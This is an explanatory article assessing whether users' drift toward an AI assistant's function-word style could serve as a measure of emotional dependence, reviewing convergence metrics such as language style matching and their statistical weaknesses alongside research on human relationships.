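# Linguistic convergence between users and AI assistants as a signal of emotional dependence

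## What are linguistic convergence and emotional dependence?

People who talk with each other tend to pick up each other's wording, including small words such as "we", "the" and "perhaps". Psychologists and linguists call this linguistic convergence (or accommodation or alignment). They have long used it as a rough measure of rapport in text because a program can detect it by counting words. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with AI assistants, and some seem to become emotionally dependent on those conversations. The companies that run the assistants have the logs, so in principle they could use the same word counts to look for users who are becoming dependent.

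In an invented example, a woman writes to an assistant late one night: "Can't sleep. Work again. Tips?" The assistant replies: "That sounds hard. Perhaps we could look at what happened today before we think about what might help." Three weeks later she writes: "Perhaps we could look at what happened with my sister before we think about what I should say to her." The topic is new, but she has picked up the assistant's phrasing, "perhaps we could" and "before we think about". Would someone who saw only the log be right to infer that she is growing dependent on the assistant, or has she just read several hundred of its sentences and begun to write like them?

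Much of what she has borrowed consists of function words, which are pronouns, articles, prepositions, negations and the other short grammatical words that appear in nearly every sentence. They are useful here because they depend so little on the topic. Two people discussing a broken boiler will both say "boiler" whether or not they like each other. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a study of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, treat function words as markers of how speakers relate to a partner and present themselves. They add that pronoun use is among the more reliable signs of personality in ordinary text.

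Linguistic convergence means that a person's language becomes more like their partner's over time. Two people who both write curtly from the first message are similar, but neither has converged on the other. Speakers can also diverge, which doesn't necessarily signal coldness. In one of the studies that Chen and colleagues review, partners' word choices and sentence structures diverged over a conversation even as they came to understand each other better. One explanation is that people settle into different roles, with one telling the story and the other listening.

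### Why people converge

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the 1970s, explains convergence by social motives. People speak more like those whose approval or company they want, and they may speak less like those they want to keep at a distance. On this account, the woman writes like the assistant because, at some level, she wants to be close to it or wants its approval.

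The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a more mechanical answer, the interactive alignment model. Hearing or reading a word or sentence structure makes it easier to produce next, an effect called priming. Someone who has just read "the man gave the woman a book" is more likely to write "the boy sent his aunt a letter" than "the boy sent a letter to his aunt". Priming also applies to meanings, and it happens largely without people noticing. Priming of sentence structure occurs even when nothing in the situation calls for repeating the structure, and it is stronger when the two sentences share words.

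Whether convergence in a chat log can tell us about a user's feelings depends on which account is right. If the woman is accommodating, her drift is evidence of her attitude to the assistant. If the assistant's sentences have primed her, her drift mostly reflects how much of its prose she has read lately, and a programmer who spends all day with a coding assistant and feels nothing for it should drift too.

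That account can apply even to a machine, which has no approval to give, because it depends on the speaker's motive, and the speaker may be wrong about the listener. A line of research known as "Computers Are Social Actors" found that people carry politeness and reciprocity over to computers. This research establishes only that accommodation toward an assistant is possible.

People also reuse a partner's words to make themselves understood. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, gather experiments in which people put more effort into their wording for partners they think less competent. Speakers repeated the expressions of a child or a non-native adult more than those of a native adult. They also repeated a computer's words more when a start-up screen presented it as a basic system rather than an advanced one. In these cases, convergence goes with a low opinion of the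 partner's abilities, which is not what a dependence monitor is meant to detect. Chen and colleagues point out that this motive should be weak with today's assistants because they write so fluently. Some users may still phrase things carefully for a machine out of habit.

Chen and colleagues suggest distinguishing the explanations by which words converge. Convergence in personal pronouns would favour a social explanation, while convergence in structural vocabulary would favour priming or a shared topic. This evidence helps but is not conclusive alone, since reading "we" can presumably prime someone to write "we", just as reading "however" primes "however".

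### Use, reliance, attachment, dependence and harm

Researchers studying emotional dependence use "reliance", "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for overlapping things, so a monitor that detects one of them has not necessarily detected the others.

Frequent use is the easiest to distinguish from emotional dependence, because a person can use an assistant for work eight hours a day and stop without missing it. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort or to steady one's feelings. The woman who cannot sleep relies on the assistant in this sense from the first night. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They stress that emotional reliance is not a problem in itself, and that affection for an AI can be meaningful without undermining well-being.

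Attachment has a stricter meaning in psychology than in everyday speech. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists the four functions of an attachment bond in the classic theory. A person wants to stay near the other, turns to them as a safe haven in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Liking a chatbot's company or sensing that "someone" is there does not meet that standard.

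Emotional dependence, which Nguyen and colleagues call emotional overreliance, is reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. The user has trouble stopping, hands important judgments over to the system, or puts it ahead of the people in their life. The definition deliberately doesn't specify an amount of reliance. In research on AI-assisted decisions, overreliance is fairly easy to distinguish from reliance because the person accepted a wrong answer from the system. Comfort has no equivalent wrong answer, and a threshold based on intensity would require deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much.

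Harm is a consequence of the relationship, such as a worse state of mind, a damaged marriage or friendship, or a shrinking social circle. Nguyen and colleagues separate it from dependence so that they can examine how often the two occur together. In the 114 conversations they analysed, behaviours related to overreliance appeared in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) instead reserves the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm. The definition matters in practice because a monitor tuned to detect the behaviours would flag several times as many people as one tuned to detect harm, yet a company could call either one a dependence detector.

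Attachment, dependence and harm are easy to confuse when someone is distressed at losing an AI. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users in which updates and technical glitches set off grief over a lost bond. Such distress is one of the four marks of attachment, but several definitions also count it as a sign of dependence, and lost sleep is a harm. People grieve for friends too, and nobody infers from that grief that the friendship was a disorder. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* leaves open whether difficulty adapting to such a loss is informative at all, after accounting for the strength of the bond and an understandable reaction to losing it.

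There is some evidence that companionship and dependence are distinct. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. They defined dependence as emotional disruption, such as distress when the AI is unavailable, or reduced control, such as difficulty in limiting the conversations. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, the companionship users scored about 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than non-users with average human contact. Among the users, each additional point of dependence was associated with about 0.75 points more loneliness, even at the same frequency of use. The sample was not random, and a single survey cannot show whether dependence makes people lonelier or lonely people become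 dependent. The results do suggest that a measure that combines companionship and dependence could miss both patterns.

### How researchers measure dependence

Researchers usually measure dependence on AI with questionnaires. Yan compares ten of them, nearly all recent, and finds that they are based on different ideas of what dependence is. Some borrow from addiction research and cover loss of control, discomfort when stopping, and interference with daily life. One such scale, in a study described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, includes trying and failing to cut back. Others measure closeness. The psychologists Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed the 15-item AI Attachment Scale over five studies with 1,259 people. It separates emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. A third group deals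 mostly with handing over tasks and thinking, which may involve no emotion. At least one questionnaire, the AIDep-22, combines attachment, reliance and loss of control, so two people could get the same total score for different reasons.

Yan found good evidence that the items within a scale are consistent with one another, but much less evidence that the scales distinguish between reliance, attachment and impaired control, predict later outcomes, or work the same way across cultures. Yan worked alone and warns that some gaps may come from the extraction rather than the original studies. These gaps matter for text measures because researchers have to check them against something. A word-count score that tracks the AI Attachment Scale would detect fondness, and researchers would need separate evidence to show that it detects dependence.

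Self-report is also an imperfect measure, because people's descriptions of their AI use can differ widely from their logged behaviour. This is one reason to study logs. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversations, but only 11.8% said that they used AI for companionship. The students may have lacked insight or been embarrassed, or the researchers' categories may have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship.

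### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Some psychologists doubt that the evidence supports the stronger labels. Dolan reports on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who examined what 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots had measured. They conclude that people form personally meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. They see a wide spectrum of involvement, whereas others have assumed a single path from warm feelings to disorder. They consider use problematic when people lose control over it, when it crowds out the rest of their lives, or when it continues despite conflict and real harm.

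In one of the 12 studies, for example, 90% of student Replika users reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The finding about support doesn't establish whether the students used Replika as a secure base, or whether any of them had tried to stop using it and failed.

However, the review was not exhaustive, two of its 12 studies were preprints, and the records of the original database search no longer exist, so outsiders cannot check what the team left out. The evidence is also thin, since the 12 studies are split between robots and chat software. The review is best read as showing that nobody has yet demonstrated a distinct addiction, not that none exists.

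Others use clinical language more readily. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioural-addiction framework. They point to clinical observations of vulnerable people whose condition worsened, in rare cases with psychotic symptoms. Their viewpoint article gives reasons to take the category seriously but does not test it. A Harvard summary of work by the researcher Julian De Freitas describes AI companions as "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirming and unlikely to reject anyone. In one study it cites, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. However, a rating of closeness covers at most part of what attachment theory requires. One paper in the scoping review *Addicted,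 attached, or just delegating?* merges the two disputed concepts by defining generative AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty in stopping.

Observers can monitor for emotional dependence without deciding whether AI addiction is a disorder, but they need a target they can recognise. Reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy is a better candidate than attachment, because many attached users are doing fine.

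### Four links from wording to warning

To get from the woman's "perhaps we could" to a warning that she is in trouble, four things have to be true.

1. The user, and not the assistant, converges. An assistant generates each reply from the conversation so far, so it can easily take on the user's style, and a similarity score rises no matter who moved. Comparing her message with the assistant's previous one does not remove the problem, as Chen and colleagues explain, because the assistant may already have adapted to her by then.

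2. Her convergence reflects closeness, rather than priming or a wish to be understood. "Closeness" also needs some care when one party is a program. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, find that people and chatbots do influence each other and talk often and about many things, and that users can perceive the replies as supportive. What a monitor could hope to pick up is the user's side of this, her own feeling of being close.

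3. Closeness of this kind leads to dependence. Of the 22 empirical studies in Yan's synthesis, none offered strong causal evidence, and most could not establish what came first. One observational study of longer-term companion-app users even linked feelings of attachment to lower loneliness and better well-being.

4. The signal is strong enough to act on for one person. Weak links get weaker when they are joined. Suppose that convergence correlated at 0.3 with closeness, that closeness correlated at 0.3 with dependence, and that nothing else connected the two ends. Convergence would then correlate with dependence at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and would account for less than 1% of the variation in it. A company could detect an effect of that size across a hundred thousand users and still have almost no idea whether this particular woman needs help.

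## How is convergence measured?

Measures of convergence begin with counts of function words, usually made with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that looks up each word in a dictionary and reports what share of the words fall into each category. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) used nine of its categories, which contain 451 words in total: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, impersonal pronouns, negations, personal pronouns, prepositions, and quantifiers such as "few" and "many". LIWC ignores context, so the "I" in a draft cover letter that a user wants help with counts the same as the "I" in a confession.

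### Language style matching

The best-known score is language style matching, or LSM. For one category, p1 and p2 are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to it:

LSM = 1 − |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2 + 0.0001)

The fraction divides the gap between the two speakers' use of a category by their combined use, and the 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither uses it. Researchers then average the scores across categories. *Effective Prediction and Important Counseling Experience for Perceived Helpfulness* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) averaged scores across nine categories for posts on a Chinese counselling forum. *Interpersonal coordination in communication* (Béres, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) used eight categories for Hungarian speakers.

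This invented example has three categories. In the last two columns, the assistant has started using more personal pronouns, but the user's language has not changed.

| Category | User | Assistant | LSM | Assistant later | LSM later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 14% | 6% | .60 | 10% | .83 |
| Articles | 5% | 8% | .77 | 8% | .77 |
| Prepositions | 11% | 13% | .92 | 13% | .92 |
| Mean | | | .76 | | .84 |

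The mean rises from .76 to .84 even though the user's language doesn't change. It would rise by the same amount if she cut her pronouns from 14% to 8.4% and the assistant stayed at 6%, so the score can't be used to tell who adapted.

Because the formula uses relative gaps, rare categories can strongly affect the average. A difference of two percentage points lowers the score for prepositions in the table by .08, but would lower the score by .50 for a category that one speaker uses at 1% and the other at 3%. A category scores 0 if only one speaker uses it and 1 if neither does.

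It is also hard to know what counts as a high score. Béres and colleagues had 124 pairs of people play a bargaining game over a video link, and computed LSM for each two-minute stretch of talk. Real partners averaged .624. The researchers then formed "pseudo pairs" of people who had played the same round under the same conditions but had not talked to each other. These averaged .573. Most of a typical LSM score therefore comes from speaking the same language and doing the same thing. The difference of .05 is a little over half a standard deviation, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a real pair would outscore a pseudo pair only about two times in three.

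*A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations* (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016) describes an extreme case in which linguistic style matching (LSM) is close to 1 even though one person always avoids the other's style. The first person uses a type of word in half of their messages, and the second uses it only in reply to messages that lack it, so both have a rate of one half. In a simulation where all speakers had the same natural rates, LSM was highest when speakers did not influence each other, because any influence moved the replier's rate away from the partner's.

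*Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) reviews 25 measures and identifies what each one captures. Proximity means that two speakers' language is similar, convergence means that it is becoming more similar, and synchrony means that both speakers depart from their own habits at the same moments. Most of the measures, including language style matching (LSM), capture proximity. Only three target convergence, although both main theories of why people adapt to each other predict it.

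### The directional measure

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, working with Michael Gamon and Susan Dumais, developed a measure that does separate the two speakers. They applied it to Twitter conversations in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (2011). For a speaker B who replies to A, and a word category t, the score is:

P(B uses t, given that A just did) − P(B uses t)

Suppose a user sends 100 replies to an assistant and uses a negation in 25 of them. Forty of the replies follow an assistant message that contained a negation, and the user negates in 14 of those 40. The score is the user's negation rate in those 40 replies minus the rate in all 100, or .35 − .25 = .10. A negative score would mean the user tends to avoid negations right after the assistant uses one. To measure the assistant's adaptation, a researcher swaps the roles and computes the score again.

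Subtracting the user's overall rate keeps a person's score from rising just because they use negations constantly with everybody. The measure also does not count some mismatches that a correlation would. If A writes only "What?", which contains no article, B can use one in the answer without failing to adapt.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee applied the measure to 220,579 exchanges from 617 films and found convergence in all nine categories, though less than on Twitter. This is surprising because a scriptwriter has no approval to gain from an invented character. The convergence must come from the scriptwriters' habits or their sense of how dialogue sounds.

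The score has a weakness that matters a good deal for chatbots. Doyle and colleagues show that it can be rewritten as:

(1 − P(A uses t)) × (P(B uses t, given that A did) − P(B uses t, given that A did not))

In the example, the user negates in 11 of the 60 replies that follow a message without a negation, or .18. The difference between .35 and .18 is about .17, and multiplying it by .60 gives .10 again. If the assistant wrote longer messages and negated in 95 out of 100, while the user reacted just as strongly, the score would drop to .05 × .17, which is less than .01. In the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the median assistant message was 271 words. Nearly every message of that length contains an article and a preposition, so there are almost no assistant messages without them to use as a comparison. The assistant's own scores have a different limit, since a category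 that already appears in 95% of its replies can rise by at most .05.

Small samples also make the score imprecise. With 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval around the score of .10 runs from roughly −.01 to .21. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee discarded pairs of characters for whom any relevant count was below 10. That cut-off is reasonable for averaging over thousands of pairs but far too low for judging one person.

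### The within-versus-between comparison

Chen and colleagues took a different approach, which resembles the pseudo pairs of the bargaining study. They described each message by its rates in ten categories, with pronouns split by person and with hedges and connectives added. They then computed the cosine similarity of two messages, which is 1 when the ten rates stand in the same proportions. Each user message got two scores, one for its similarity to the assistant message just before it and one for its similarity to a random assistant message from somebody else's conversation. A regression combines them:

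similarity = β0 + β1 × within + β2 × turn + β3 × within × turn + u + ε

"Within" is 1 for the user's own assistant and 0 for the random one, and "turn" is the turn number minus the average. u accounts for some conversations having higher similarity throughout, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The round numbers below are close to the estimates for users.

- β0 is the similarity to a random assistant message at the average turn, say .55.
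- β1 is the extra similarity to the user's own assistant. If it is .04, the similarity within the conversation is .59.
- β2 is the change per turn in similarity to random assistant messages. A value near 0 means that users are not drifting toward assistant prose in general as they go along.
- β3 is the growth per turn of the extra similarity. If it is .004, the similarity within the conversation is .574 four turns before the average turn and .606 four turns after it, while the comparison with random messages stays at .55.

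Like LSM, β1 rises whether the user or the assistant adapts to the other, so Chen and colleagues fitted the regression twice, once for user messages that follow assistant messages and once for the reverse. They attribute growth in convergence to the side whose regression has a positive β3.

The results depend somewhat on analytic choices. An initial analysis gave a β3 for users that just missed statistical significance (p = .056), while a second program, which drew different random messages from the same conversations, gave p = .003. Ten further draws all produced significant growth, between .0028 and .0047 per turn. The choice of turns mattered more. Starting at the second eligible turn instead of the first halved the users' growth to .002, which was no longer significant, though this also left less data. Including the assistant's first reply changed its trend from flat to clearly declining.

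The comparison also removes convergence toward phrases the assistant uses with everyone, which may be useful to a dependence monitor. The sleepless woman picked up "perhaps we could", which is presumably one of those phrases. She has moved about as much toward the messages in strangers' conversations as toward her own assistant's, so the gap between the two hardly changes. Her drift would appear in β2, the term that Chen and colleagues use to check that nothing else is going on.

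### Topic, length and pasted text

Two speakers may use similar language because they share a topic, even when neither has influenced the other. Chen and colleagues drew their random messages from all conversations, so a programmer's question might be compared with a reply about a poem. The extra similarity to the user's own assistant was .055 in coding conversations and .018 in a mixed group that included casual chat, role-play and translation. They attribute the high coding figure to shared topic. The pseudo pairs in the bargaining study avoid most of this problem because everyone was playing the same game. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee tested for topic by comparing a line with the partner's next-but-one reply. The topic had usually not changed by then, but convergence fell in every category, so topic cannot account for all of it.

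Pronouns complicate measurement because, as Doyle and colleagues point out, one speaker's "you" is the other speaker's "me". An assistant that asks "How did you feel?" invites an answer containing "I". A measure that tracks "you" and "I" separately counts that answer as a mismatch, even though the user is following the assistant closely.

Length distorts the scores even more. The median user message in the logs of Chen and colleagues had 18 words, and in a message that short each pronoun adds 5.6 percentage points to the pronoun rate. If 6% of the assistant's words are pronouns, a user message with no pronouns has an LSM of 0, a message with one has .96, and a message with two has .70. Litterer and colleagues cite work in which utterances with about the same true coordination differed by up to .15 in LSM purely because of their length. That is three times the gap between real and pseudo pairs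 in the bargaining game, although Béres and colleagues scored longer stretches of talk, which should give steadier scores.

This may be why two measures can disagree about the same material. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) applied LSM to single turns from the film dialogues. The original lines matched the preceding line better than random lines did in only one of the nine categories, auxiliary verbs, although the directional measure had found convergence in all nine. The turns averaged 11 words, but the LSM sample was also much smaller, at 1,000 conversations, so noise from short lines is probably not the whole explanation.

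Message length can also make a user appear to echo the assistant when they don't. Suppose that 1.5% of a user's words are negations, whatever the assistant writes. An 18-word message from the user then has a 24% chance of containing at least one negation, and a 60-word message has a 60% chance. If the user writes longer replies to longer messages, their negations will tend to follow the assistant's, and the directional score will be positive. *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) notes that the same would happen with words whose second letter is "r".

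One study tested how much reply length affects measured convergence, using 51,498 utterances from US Supreme Court hearings and over 30,000 from discussions among Wikipedia editors. It measured matching with mutual information, or how much knowing whether one message contains a category of word, such as articles, reduces uncertainty about whether the next one does. Controlling for reply length shrank the lawyers' apparent matching of the judges by a factor of 6.7 for impersonal pronouns, 5.3 for auxiliary verbs and 4.8 for articles. The judges' matching of the lawyers fell to practically zero in five of eight categories. Earlier researchers had read the lawyers' greater matching as deference to people of higher status, but most of the difference between lawyers and judges disappeared once reply length was controlled for.

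Some matching remained after the correction. Gao and colleagues tested whether context could explain it by shuffling the replies within each dialogue, which keeps the speakers and the general topic but breaks the link between a message and its answer. In at least one of the two datasets, the remaining matching was too strong for context alone to explain. People do echo each other's function words from turn to turn, but less than it appears from the uncorrected scores.

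Pasted text can distort measures of convergence in chat logs, a problem that studies of speech never had. User messages in the GPT-4o logs averaged 324 words although the median was 18, and Chen and colleagues attribute the long tail mostly to pasted prompts. When someone pastes in an email from a landlord, the program measures the landlord's style. It also counts the assistant's words as the user's when someone pastes back the assistant's draft and asks for a shorter version, which inflates the measured similarity between them.

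### Languages with missing categories

LIWC's dictionaries for different languages do not all contain the same categories. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) applied the directional measure to ChatGPT logs in eight languages. The Russian, Turkish and Chinese dictionaries have no category for articles, and the Italian one lacks impersonal pronouns, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and adverbs, which leaves five of the nine categories. ChatGPT's mean score was .135 in Italian and .068 in English, but the English mean would be .086 over the five categories in the Italian dictionary, so about a quarter of the apparent difference between the two languages comes from the dictionary.

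A category missing from the dictionary can inflate the LSM score. Huang and colleagues list articles among their nine categories for Chinese posts. If the dictionary contains no articles, both speakers have a rate of zero and the formula returns a perfect match. If the other eight categories averaged .60, the empty one would raise the overall score to .64. Instead of a dictionary, Béres and colleagues used software that identifies the grammatical class of each Hungarian word. A company with users worldwide would need something similar, or a separate standard of comparison for each language.

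### Steady echoes and growing similarity

Chen and colleagues report that users grow more similar to their assistant over a conversation, while Blevins finds no consistent trend in how strongly users echo it from turn to turn. Both findings can be true because the directional measure subtracts the user's overall rate, which can change.

Suppose an assistant consistently uses negations in 40% of its messages. In the first week, a user uses them in 24% of replies to messages that contain a negation and 14% of other replies, or 18% of replies overall. The directional score is 24% minus 18%, or .06. By the fourth week, the two rates have risen to 44% and 34%, and the overall rate to 38%. The score is still .06, even though the user's overall rate has more than doubled and now almost equals the assistant's.

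Blevins suggests that steady coordination will add up to growing similarity by itself. This holds only if some of each adjustment lasts. If every echo faded before the next message, a user could coordinate at the same rate for a year and end up where she started, and echoes did weaken quickly in the skipped-turn test on film dialogue. Accumulation may also not explain the growth that Chen and colleagues found. A user who had moved lastingly toward her assistant's style should also be closer to the assistant's next message, so the gap should have widened in both of their regressions, but it widened only in the one for users. That pattern would fit better with users echoing the latest message more strongly over time, a trend Blevins did not find.

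### What a monitor could use

Monitoring dependence requires assessing one person over weeks or months, and none of these measures can do that in its current form. LSM cannot show whether the user or the assistant changed style. The within-versus-between regression describes an average over many conversations. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate trend to each conversation, similarity rose in 50.2% of them, about what chance would produce.

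The directional measure isolates the user's response, but it needs a lot of data. The average score for users in the English ChatGPT logs was about .035. With rates of negation like those in the first example, a user would have to send roughly 900 replies before a score of that size in one category was two standard errors from zero. Averaging nine categories could reduce this to about 100 replies if the categories were independent and equally informative, which is optimistic. To detect a change as large as the score itself, the monitor would need about twice as many replies in each of the two periods.

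Doyle and colleagues designed a model for this kind of sparse data that uses odds instead of differences in probability. In the earlier example, the odds that the user negates are 14 to 26 after an assistant's negation and 11 to 49 otherwise. The first odds are 2.4 times the second, and this ratio does not shrink when the assistant negates more often. The model also pulls the estimate for any pair with few messages toward the group average. In simulations with an average of five exchanges per pair, it recovered the true strength of alignment across the group much more consistently than the older measures. Litterer and colleagues recommend the model, along with a regression that controls for message length, but want more testing of both. In monitoring, the pull toward the average prevents alarms based on a handful of messages, but it also hides an unusual user until there is a lot of text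 from them.

The most promising option is probably a simpler one, in which a company could compute a user's function-word rates each month and compare them with a fixed sample of the assistant's prose, matched for topic and language. Because the sample stays the same, any change in the distance between the two must come from the user's writing. Other users' scores over the same months would show how much people's writing changes in general. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Blevins tested this method, because both studied change within single conversations.

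Pooling a month of short messages removes most of the noise, if there are enough of them. Estimating a pronoun rate of 14% to within one percentage point takes about 4,800 words, or some 270 messages of median length. In practice it takes more, because the words in a message are not independent. The company would have to link the user's conversations over time and strip out pasted text. It would also need a record of how much of the assistant's prose the user had read, since exposure alone should cause some drift through priming. Someone who writes to an assistant only on a few very bad nights would never produce enough text to be scored.

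## What do style matching and pronouns reveal about human relationships?

Psychologists first tested style matching in *Linguistic Style Matching in Social Interaction* (Niederhoffer and Pennebaker, 2002). In two experiments, one with 130 students and one with 32, pairs of students talked in private online chat rooms. A third study analysed the official transcripts of the Watergate tapes, on which Richard Nixon talks with his aides H. R. Haldeman, John Ehrlichman and John Dean. Speakers matched each other's style in all three studies, both over whole conversations and from turn to turn. But the amount of matching was unrelated to how highly participants and outside judges rated the conversation.

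Researchers who study gesture and posture had treated coordination as a sign of rapport. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker proposed instead that people match each other when they are engaged, meaning they are paying close attention to each other, even if they are having a furious row. Taylor and Thomas (2008), in *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, point out that coordination was poor in Nixon's final conversations with Dean, when suspicion was high and both men were trying to dominate. That could equally reflect a loss of engagement or a loss of trust, and it is only one pair of speakers.

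If style matching reflects engagement, a monitor that uses it to detect emotional dependence could also flag users who are engaged but not dependent, such as someone arguing with an assistant about a refund.

### Speed dates and instant messages

The best-known evidence that style matching predicts relationship outcomes comes from a 2011 paper by Molly Ireland, James Pennebaker and four colleagues. They first analysed 40 four-minute speed dates between students, chosen from a larger set to include both good and bad conversations. Each person spoke about 430 words per date and reported within a day whether they wanted to see the other again. The odds that both said yes were 3.05 times as high for each additional standard deviation of style matching. Both said yes after 33.3% of the dates with above-median matching and 9.1% of the rest.

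With 40 dates, those percentages can only be 6 out of 18 and 2 out of 22. If two of the six successes had fallen in the other group instead, the rates would have been 22% and 18%. The main test used the continuous score rather than the median split, but its result is not much more secure, because the published coefficient and standard error imply a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.05 to 8.7. An odds ratio of 3 also only roughly doubles the chance of mutual interest, from the overall rate of 20% (8 of 40 dates) to about 43%.

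In the second study, researchers collected ten days of instant messages from 86 student couples who messaged each other daily, and asked them three months later whether they were still together. The odds of still being together were 1.95 times as high for each standard deviation increase in style matching (confidence interval about 1.15 to 3.3). Of the couples above the median for style matching, 76.7% were still dating, compared with 53.5% of the others.

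This is a sizeable difference between groups, but it is a poor guide to whether any one couple will last. If someone predicted that the 43 high-matching couples would last and the other 43 would break up, they would be right about 33 of the first group and 20 of the second, or 53 of the 86 couples. They would be right about 56 if they predicted that every couple would last.

Asking people also predicted outcomes better than counting their words. A seven-item satisfaction questionnaire had an odds ratio of 2.40 for staying together, and two questions about similarity had an odds ratio of 5.16 for mutual interest after a speed date. But style matching added information the satisfaction questionnaire missed, since it was almost uncorrelated with satisfaction (r = .11) and predicted staying together even after the researchers accounted for satisfaction. Such a measure would be valuable in studying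 AI use, where people's own accounts are often unreliable.

Ireland and colleagues also checked whether a few word categories were driving the results, but no category or group of categories reliably predicted the outcomes. This does not support the idea that convergence in pronouns is the social part of convergence, although such an effect could easily go undetected in samples this small.

Some journalists turned the findings into dating advice. *Little words*, a 2011 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, criticises an article whose headline implied that short words could make people fall in love. The data were correlational, and Ireland and colleagues suspected that matching and engagement increase each other. In the comments, the post's author adds that correlations between function words and psychological traits are robust by the standards of social psychology but "still rather weak"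 in absolute terms.

### Attempts to find the link again

A later master's thesis analysed 174 four-minute speed dates, more than four times as many as the original study, and found no link between language style and interest in another date. One possible reason is that people adapt their style to the other person whether or not they are attracted to them.

Similar people may like each other without having converged. Ireland's dissertation, *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* (2011), therefore tested convergence against two kinds of similarity that could exist before the conversation. Convergence predicted the romantic interest of both men and women in her first study, but only men's in the second.

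The most thorough follow-up, *Associations between language style matching and relationship commitment and satisfaction* (Bierstetel et al., 2020), examined why matching might help couples last. The researchers expected couples who matched more to be more committed, though not necessarily more satisfied. Their first sample, 41 couples with young children, partly supported this. Matching was associated with a sense of moral obligation to stay (standardised coefficient .33), but not reliably with the partners' estimates of how likely they were to stay together.

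The link was not significant in a second sample of 79 dating couples. The team then asked other laboratories for data and registered its predictions before analysing three more samples: 99 teenage couples, 95 married couples and 69 couples expecting their first child. None of the three showed the predicted link, and among the married couples, more matching went with slightly less commitment. Across all 383 couples, matching correlated at .05 with commitment (confidence interval −.05 to .15) and at .10 with satisfaction (just below zero to .20).

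Two of the samples also had follow-ups, one after about two months and the other after about nine. Matching did not predict changes in commitment or satisfaction in either, and in the longer one, commitment and satisfaction did not predict changes in matching. This is the closest the couples research comes to testing whether a change in style goes with a change in attachment, which is the relevant question for monitoring, though only 42 couples completed the longer follow-up.

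The null results are somewhat more credible because Richard Slatcher, who ran the first study, also co-wrote the 2011 paper and had little to gain from them. However, the team did not retest the 2011 finding itself. They measured commitment rather than break-ups, and mostly recorded arguments in a laboratory rather than everyday messages. Many partners also scored near the top of the commitment scales, which makes correlations harder to detect. The claim that matching predicts whether couples stay together therefore still depends on the original 86 couples, and Bierstetel and colleagues suggest that future research start by retesting it.

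Their scores also show how much LSM depends on the amount of text. The first sample averaged .91 (SD = .03) over forty minutes of conversation, compared with .624 for two-minute stretches of the Hungarian bargaining game. A score of .85 would be exceptionally high in the game but unusually low among these couples, so a company could not apply a threshold from one study to its own logs.

### Conflict, power and groups

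Bowen, Winczewski and Collins (2017), in *Language Style Matching in Romantic Partners' Conflict and Support Interactions*, recorded 91 couples discussing either a problem in the relationship or one partner's personal worry. When couples discussed a relationship problem, more matching went with less positive emotion and a feeling that the partner was less responsive. This fits the engagement account better than the idea that matching tracks liking, since people who answer an accusation in kind are paying attention.

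A hostage-taker, however, may match a police negotiator's language without growing fond of him. Taylor and Thomas analysed nine hostage negotiations from US police departments, four of which ended peacefully through negotiation. They divided each into six periods and compared how the negotiator and hostage-taker used 18 categories of words. Matching was higher overall in the four successful cases. In the unsuccessful ones, it rose and fell as the two sides failed to sustain it. A steady level of matching may matter more than a high one, but nine cases are too few to settle that.

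Ireland suggests in Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation* that matching makes conversation more comfortable but can derail more ordinary kinds of negotiation. *The Cooperation Link* describes experiments in which the effect depended on the balance of power. In one, mimicry was associated with better results when equals cooperated and when unequal partners competed. The same behaviour can thus have different implications depending on people's goals.

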